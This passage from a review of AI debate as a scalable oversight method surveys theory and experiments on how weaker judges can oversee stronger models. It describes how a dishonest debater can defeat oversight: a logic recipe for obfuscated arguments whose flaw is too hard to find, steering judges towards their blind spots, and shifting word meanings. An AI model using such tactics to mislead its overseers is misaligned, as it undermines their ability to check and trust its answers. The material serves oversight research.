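Another difficulty is that some conclusions change if a single sub-answer changes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol that catches a false answer with probability 1/*ρ*ᵈ, where *ρ* measures this sensitivity and *d* is the number of levels into which the debaters break the problem. With a sensitivity of 3 and five levels, that is 1 in 243. An honest debater therefore needs to break up the problem in a way that is less sensitive to each part, or the judge has to make many more checks.

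Debaters may also argue badly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most of the wrong verdicts people gave after debates happened because the debater defending the correct answer made mistakes, especially in choosing quotations. Better debaters would make fewer mistakes, but they might still fail against an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard for anyone involved to locate.

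Equal ability is easier to arrange, since developers can have a model debate a copy of itself. But equally able debaters may not have equally good positions. In the digit game with six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when moving second and only 67.4% when moving first. Developers can correct for this by holding each debate twice, once in each order, but it is harder to correct for a question on which the truth takes longer to defend.

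### Questions that favour the liar

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this problem with a simple model. The world is a long list of facts, and each argument reveals one of them. The debaters can't lie about the facts, but they choose which to reveal. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but doesn't take into account that the debaters chose which facts to reveal, and stops listening after each side has made *N* arguments.

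If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

A question can be unfair to the honest debater. Suppose a machine is safe only if all 20 of its parts are sound, each part independently has a 50% chance of being sound, and each side gets ten arguments. The machine is safe. The honest debater shows that ten parts are sound, while the liar talks about something else. Because the other ten parts remain unproven, the judge puts the chance that the machine is safe at 1 in 1,024.

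A debate can also be unstable. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of 20 switches are up. The judge learns nothing about the lamp from seeing 19 of them, because the last could reverse the answer. But if most switches are usually down, the judge may become confident after each argument and change sides after the next.

Finally, a liar can distract the judge with a problem that sounds serious, and the honest debater has to spend one or more turns explaining why it isn't. If the liar does this enough times, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the real case.

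General claims can solve the first two problems. The honest debater can say that all 20 parts are sound and challenge the liar to name one that isn't, and the judge then inspects only that part. For the lamp, the debaters can keep halving the set of switches, as they did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey think that such claims, and a judge who holds the debaters to them, are probably critical to the success of debate. But if a part is faulty and the opponent can't find it, the false claim that every part is sound goes unrefuted, so this solution depends more on able opponents.

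The truth does better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The debaters then present their strongest facts first. Suppose the liar has one fact that favours the false answer by 8 to 1, and the honest debater has five that each favour the true answer by 2 to 1. If the judge starts from even odds, they will favour the false answer by 4 to 1 after each debater has presented one fact, be undecided after the honest debater's third, and favour the true answer by 4 to 1 after the fifth. A longer debate helps the honest debater here because the liar runs out of evidence first.

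Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of the speakers often changes the result, the debate probably isn't a reliable way to find the truth. Developers could check for this warning sign without knowing the answers. But a result that stays the same can still be wrong. In the example of the machine with 20 parts, the judge is badly wrong whoever speaks first.

When a question is too hard to settle in the time allowed, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who says so and successfully defends that claim. This would prevent some wrong verdicts, but if it is too easy to argue that nobody can know the answer, debate becomes useless.

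### When the judge is wrong about the last point

Even a perfect refutation won't persuade a judge who doesn't follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic problems on which a model had judged a debate wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's case.

A judge may be able to check the last step of an argument without understanding much of the rest. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a very long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. The judge might still see that a conclusion follows from the statements before it without knowing what its terms mean. They worried more about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy.

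Voting works well against random errors. If each judge has a 20% chance of getting a question wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority of 11 judges will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if 80% of people get a question wrong, perhaps because they share a misconception, the majority of 11 will be wrong almost 99% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much voting helps when judges share some of their errors. With *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the jury's error is that of a single judge multiplied by

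(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Nine judges cut the variance to a ninth if *r* is zero, but only by half if *r* is 0.44, the same as two independent judges would. At that *r*, adding more judges can never cut it below 44% of a single judge's variance. The best of ten three-model juries in this study was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

A liar in a debate can also choose which of the judge's errors to exploit. In the small game tree above, a wrong verdict on six of the eight endings would not change who wins. But if the judge wrongly rejected Alice's good answer to B1 or to B2, Bob could defeat her true claim by raising that objection. He can learn to exploit such an error if the judge makes it every time, but he can't plan for it if it happens at random. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate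 towards the judge's cognitive blind spots in this way.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy. He expects them to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that they can amplify biases the jurors share. Both claims have some evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known science and technology. After the debates, group votes were right 62.5% of the time and individuals 57.6%, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

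Carro and colleagues also formed juries of seven models and let them discuss each debate. They had instructed most of the models in each jury to hold the same true or false belief about the topic. When all seven were copies of one model, jurors in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In juries of different models, minority jurors gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical models may count against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also note that the models may simply have followed the instruction more stubbornly when the belief was false.

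Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to protect the debate itself. It assumes that people are wrong about some small share of questions but nobody knows which. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may write a rule that picks out, say, 1% of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments.

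It is unclear what the 1% should be a share of. If it is 1% of the questions people normally face, the debaters may end up asking only strange questions within that 1%, and people could be wrong about all of them while being right about the other 99%. The rule can also defeat true claims. A commenter pointed out that if a claim depends on only a few rare questions, Bob can replace all their answers.

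One suggestion for measuring people's error rate was to give some of the questions to larger expert teams with more time and see how often the answers change. Another was to raise the share Bob may overrule until debate stops making progress, then lower it slightly. That would make the protection as strong as it can be while debate still makes progress, which may not be strong enough.

### How little the judge has to inspect

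If a debate needs very few human judgments, developers can make each one carefully. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must inspect, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The paper proves that for essentially every problem debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and puts it at around 20 for a question a million bits long.

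The proof uses cross-examination:

1. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that leads to her answer. Each step combines two earlier bits into a new one.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads Bob's message to find the step, then reads its two inputs and its result, and checks whether the result follows.

If the calculation has about a million steps, it takes 20 bits to identify the wrong step and three more to check it. For a trillion steps, the total is 43 bits. Alice may have to write a huge amount, but the judge reads almost none of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must inspect at least about 20 bits, and checking at random would save at most three.

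Most of those bits only tell the judge where to look, and the verdict depends on a single step. A developer could have a hundred people check that step, or give one expert a week to check it, which would remove nearly all random errors. Such checking would do much less about a misconception that all the checkers share, and one such error at that step decides the debate.

The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges a step. A step that combines two bits is easy to get right, but in the last step of a real debate the judge might have to decide whether a sentence is misleading or a risk is acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some of the steps were questions about human values.

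## False arguments whose flaw is too hard to find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics questions to see whether an honest expert could reliably beat a dishonest one.

### Debates about physics

*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than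 90% of the time.

Early debates weren't reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged awkward questions, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that an iceberg's "displacement" increases when the air inside it escapes, switching between a meaning that included the air and one that didn't. To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent as it was when it made a claim. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could play the copy.

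A third problem survived these changes. Elizabeth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. The dishonest side could argue:

1. By the Bernoulli principle, a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster.
2. Applied to these pipes, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one of them.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
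4. Water therefore squirts farther from that pipe.

Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong. If the water loses no energy, it must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The Bernoulli principle assumes no energy is lost, so an argument based on it shouldn't find any difference. But she couldn't say which step was mistaken, so the honest side had nothing to challenge. It could have presented the perpetual motion argument instead, but the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments about unfamiliar physics, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

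In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long and have only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. This claim rests on their experience, since they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

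### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 plausible steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is wrong. The honest debater knows that some step must be wrong but not which one, and the rules require them to challenge one. If they choose at random, then 99 times in 100 the judge will check a correct step and the dishonest debater will win.

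The honest debater could admit to not knowing where the flaw is and ask the judge to reject the argument anyway. But a liar attacking a true argument could say exactly the same thing:

| | False argument | True argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | 100, one of them wrong | 100, all right |
| **Defender's position** | Every step is right | Every step is right |
| **Opponent's position** | Some step is wrong, but it is too hard to find | Some step is wrong, but it is too hard to find |
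| **A randomly chosen step turns out to be right** | 99% of the time | Always |

When an opponent can't name a flaw in an argument, a judge who sides with the opponent will reject every complicated truth, and a judge who sides with the defender will accept most obfuscated falsehoods. A few random checks hardly help. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and, if it is false, exactly one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten different steps at random and finds them all right should lower the probability that the argument is false only from 50% to 47%. Checking all 100 steps would settle the matter, but it would also make the debate unnecessary.

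Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell true arguments from false ones. But true arguments about the physics questions were also long and fragile. Two that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 claims each, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

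The difficulty arises partly because experts don't usually base what they know on arguments that a layperson can check. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have worked out badly before. This is a good reason, but the physicist can't easily prove it to a judge and has to build a much longer argument from simpler ideas.

### How little work the lie takes

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic for making such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

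1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, and if A is true, it is the other way round. Exactly one of them is false, and the liar doesn't need to know which.

When the opponent challenges one of the two, the liar splits it again with a new statement, worded so that a true assertion never gets a false part. After ten rounds, the full argument would end in 1,024 assertions, only one of them false. The liar has written only 20, because nobody expands the ones the opponent didn't challenge. An opponent who is guessing has to guess right ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Each further round requires the liar to write two more assertions and doubles the number of places where the flaw could be.

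A false argument whose flaw is too hard to find is a direct challenge to Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Making the debaters equally capable doesn't help, because a copy of the liar knows no more about where the flaw is than the liar does. If training rewards the winner of each debate, it will reward this kind of lie almost every time.

How far the problem extends depends on whether the honest side can explain to the judge why the flaw is hard to find. A quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors. A liar can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below a certain point and none above it. An honest debater who could tell which claim was false could use that knowledge to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this lie would work in a real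 debate, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is far harder than finding a mistake in the proof that the test works. The judge would then see that failing to find a factor is little evidence that the number is prime. For the physics arguments, they found no explanation of this kind that a judge could follow.

### Writing out every step

One solution is to allow only arguments that the debaters can write out in full. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice must write out every step, so Bob can always find a wrong one if her argument is false. The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. In the basic version, the honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of steps needed to solve the problem, however much computing power the liar has. For a million steps, log T is about 20. The number of human judgments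 stays the same however long the reasoning is.

A second version allows for human answers that vary. Alice states the probability that a step comes out as "yes", and each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The step comes out as "yes" if the fractional part of their sum is below Alice's probability. For example, if Alice says 50% and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, and the step comes out as "yes" because 0.3 is below 0.5. Alice therefore can't report 100 heads in a row from a fair coin. If Bob disputes one of her probabilities, the judge estimates it by sampling.

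The number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can be very large. In the version of the rules in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the judge takes 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples, where *d* is about 150 times a measure of how strongly the result depends on the human answers. If that measure is 1, the judge needs at least 19 million samples. A tighter proof might reduce this number.

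Having to write everything out is probably a bigger obstacle. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Experts who rely on intuition may not have such an explanation.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep debates short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. They first published the idea in 2025. Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities, and it is up to Alice to show that one of them is wrong. The debate works like this:

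1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. A computer draws true-or-false answers for the subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would then be true.
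5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the computer's draw.

In each round, Alice's payoff is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's estimate)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 if the claim is found true and 0 if it is found false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose the weight is 1, Bob gave a claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice said "too high". Alice gains 0.9 if a person finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the person finds it true. The weights increase from round to round, so that exposing a bad estimate late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

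Now suppose Alice defends the false conclusion with 100 steps, arranged in ten parts of ten steps each. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step. He can estimate:

| Claim | Chance that it is true | Bob's reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The conclusion** | 0% | He knows it is false |
| **Each of the ten parts** | 90% | One part in ten contains the wrong step |
| **Each of the ten steps in the part Alice picks** | 99% | There is a 1 in 10 chance that this is the bad part, and then one step in ten is wrong |

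These estimates are consistent with each other, and if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, 99% is exactly right for the step she ends up with. On average, she gains nothing by claiming that any of the estimates is too high or too low. She also misses the reward at the start because Bob's first estimate contradicted her answer, so she would have done better to tell the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her to this on average with comparable computing effort. In the proof, however, Bob's effort grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice may use only a few at a time. The proof finds this Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

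### True arguments that are too fragile

Bob can use the same estimates dishonestly. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and all 100 steps are right. Bob says that one of the steps is wrong, and gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice can show only that he is off by one percentage point on each step, and the penalty for that may be smaller than what he gains by denying the conclusion. The rules therefore work for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

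Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, *ρ*, to measure how much errors in an argument's subclaims can affect its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. When 100 subclaims all have to be right, *ρ* is 100, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong can be as high as 100%.

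By contrast, if 60 of 90 studies support a drug, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the 90 support it. That is a quarter of the 60, so *ρ* is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study can produce at most a 4% doubt about the claim. To deny the claim completely, Bob would have to give at least one sound study a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice could profit from an error that large.

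If Alice can't find a stable way to break up a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because an honest Bob can still beat false arguments. Developers would miss some true answers, but training wouldn't reward false ones. This guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which the 2026 version corrects.

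The October 2026 paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gets stronger guarantees for the same kinds of argument with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that too few errors would be enough to overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until a person judges the last one.

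In the drug example, if Alice's claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies she relies on don't support it, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. If each study's support rests on a similar vote among 90 pieces of evidence, the chance that a debate ends at a false claim is at least one in 16. Running 47 such debates would then expose her with 95% probability, while checking everything would take 8,100 judgments. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so she loses under the rules for using such a fragile argument.

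Bob never has to work out which subclaims are false. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier rules guarantee this only on average, and only if Bob adapts to Alice's strategy.

The paper also proves that other rules that rely only on people's answers to questions can't do much better. With *d* levels of subclaims, any such rule needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to *ρᵈ*. If an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, people must check a large share of them. Chen and colleagues cite a similar proof for a generator that argues without an opponent. These protocols therefore protect judges from obfuscated arguments by rejecting fragile arguments, including true ones.

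### How many real arguments are stable

Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science, are often stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think a programmer could make the case for a piece of code stable by providing enough overlapping tests that doubts about any one wouldn't matter much. They suggest that debaters could use Lean to check mathematical proofs, which are usually fragile.

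Other important claims are fragile, and a proof checker can't verify them. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions. To show that a large program contains no hidden back door, Alice has to be right about every part of it. Developers would most like to check this kind of claim if they didn't trust the system that wrote the program. Tests may not help, because whoever hid the back door could make sure that ordinary tests don't trigger it.

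The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among its key assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, here doing AI research inside a company. To justify the assumption, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. This justification requires stability, for which the sketch provides no evidence. The sketch also warns that good judgment about which research to pursue may be hard to defend step by step, so debate might reject sound research plans.

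According to the sketch, another gap in prover-estimator debate is that a dishonest debater could define a word differently from one subclaim to the next, as in the iceberg debate. Questioning a copy of the debater would expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. The institute hopes future rules will combine it with this kind of questioning.

There is little evidence about how often AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments. The institute lists this as an open question, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the problem unsolved. Recent debate experiments may not test it. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message accounted for all of debate's improvement over a single adviser. For three pairs of models, judges reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. An obfuscated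 argument misleads the judge over many rounds of challenge and reply, so a debate decided by the first message can't show whether models would use one.

The physics debates remain the most direct evidence, but they may understate the risk. When a reader asked about testing the arguments on other experts, one of the researchers replied that AI models might be able to make false arguments whose flaws are too hard to find, even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

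## Experiments in which judges hear both sides

Researchers have mostly measured how often judges choose the right answer after hearing both sides, which is simpler than testing whether debaters can hide a flaw. The judge usually chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after no help and after consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser who usually can't choose which answer to defend.

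It is harder for debate to improve on a judge's unaided accuracy than to beat consultancy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by ten points, but only because the lone adviser made the judge less accurate, and the judge does no better after a debate than with no help.

The debaters also need some advantage over the judge, which researchers have provided in two ways. Some hide a text from the judge, usually a story that the debaters have read and can quote. The judge starts out knowing almost nothing, so even a little honest information helps. Others show everyone the same question and use debaters that are more capable than the judge. This is closer to the problem of overseeing systems that reason better than people, but the judge may already know many of the answers, which leaves less room for a debate to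 improve the judge's accuracy.

### Debates about a hidden story

Early results with hidden texts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing arguments for a right answer and for a wrong one. These arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments.

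Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and prolong the debate, for a small deduction from their own scores. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

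When GPT-4 argued, judges were no more accurate in debate than in consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted little and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people seemed to make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best ways to cheat.

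### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested whether this pattern holds as models become more persuasive. The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models. Many drafted an argument several times, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive draft. The debaters then competed in a tournament, and each received separate Elo ratings for defending right and wrong answers.

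Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were also right more often when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other. With lone consultants the opposite happened: choosing the most persuasive drafts helped the defenders of wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate. With the best debaters and consultants, the results were:

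| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |

This is the strongest early evidence for a truth advantage. The same debater argued both sides, so a difference in skill can't explain the advantage. The AI judge was no better than chance without help, so it wasn't already inclined towards the right answers. The model that picked the drafts couldn't tell which answer was right and selected only for persuasiveness, but this still helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

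But the rules may have produced much of this advantage. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only these. Compared with when they saw both quotations and arguments, judges did worse with only the arguments, because debaters found it easier to lie, and much better with only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the liar, and the honest debater benefited mainly from evidence that nobody could fake, like the pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit game.

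More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, so part of the growth in the advantage may be due to better quoting. The researchers expected that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A quotation can also mislead, but an opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that corrects it.

The models' reluctance to lie could also explain part of the result. They often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers used the most plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts is also a milder form of optimization than training debaters to win, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

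### When the judge can see everything

Debate has helped less when no text is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested debate on nine sets of questions, three of which came with a hidden text. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They also did better with debate than with no help on the questions with a hidden text, but on the others debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. The researchers suspect that models judge debates badly partly because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

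They also let the advisers choose which answer to defend. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often. Debate is therefore useful if the verdicts are to serve as rewards, even where it does little to improve overall accuracy.

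Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critic helps a judge who can see everything. In their experiments, a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, so neither side had to defend a position it had not chosen. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

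| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B** | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash** | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5** | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| **gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B** | Programs | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
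| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the top three pairings, though the gain in the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In all three, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The judge also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

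Where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap with debate on the programming problems.

In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic came within three points of the critic's own score. A better critic could therefore raise the judge's accuracy as generators improve. But these critics gave their own verdicts, and nobody instructed them to defend a falsehood. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can use honest criticism, but not that the judge will side with the truth when one side is trying to mislead.

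### Judges who already have an opinion

People's existing beliefs can also make them reject a good argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite, argued either both sides or one side chosen at random.

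Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report a ten-point advantage for debate, but accuracy was already nearly two points higher before the debates than before consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics.

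The difference between debate and consultancy was mostly in how often people abandoned right answers:

| Confidence at the start | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| **Moderate** | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| **Strong** | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

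The differences in corrected answers could all be due to chance, but the differences in abandoned answers are too large for that. Hearing an opponent seems to have protected people from false arguments without making them noticeably more receptive to true ones.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, ordinary AI judges were 69.8% accurate after a debate, about the same as people. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

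### People gain where weaker models don't

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues described debates on little-known technology. In one of them, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and then given up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

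Of the 507 participants in the human experiments, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Because the debate group began below 50%, its accuracy would have risen even if the debates had only confused people into guessing again. But the debates seem to have done more than that. Nineteen people, or 35% of those who began wrong, switched to the right answer, while four, or 11% of those who began right, switched to the wrong one. Confusion alone should have moved both groups at about the same rate. Still, with so few judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. People who began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners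 had never existed, were right only 44% of the time after the debate.

AI judges got much less out of the debates:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters)** | 74.4% | 62.8% |
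| **Gemma 3 (4 billion)** | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| **Qwen2.5 (7 billion)** | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly larger than chance would explain. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. The smaller ones tended to favour whichever side came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, so the order determined many of its verdicts. Its loss is therefore poor evidence that false arguments are more persuasive.

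### Correct minorities that give way

Carro and colleagues' results for AI juries seem less favorable to the truth. Juries of three models behaved much as the juries of seven had. In juries of three, minority jurors abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the jury was uniform (25.8% versus 17.7% of the time), but less often when it was mixed (18.7% versus 25.8%). Correct minorities in the uniform juries of three had reported slightly more confidence than incorrect ones, so lower confidence doesn't explain why they gave way.

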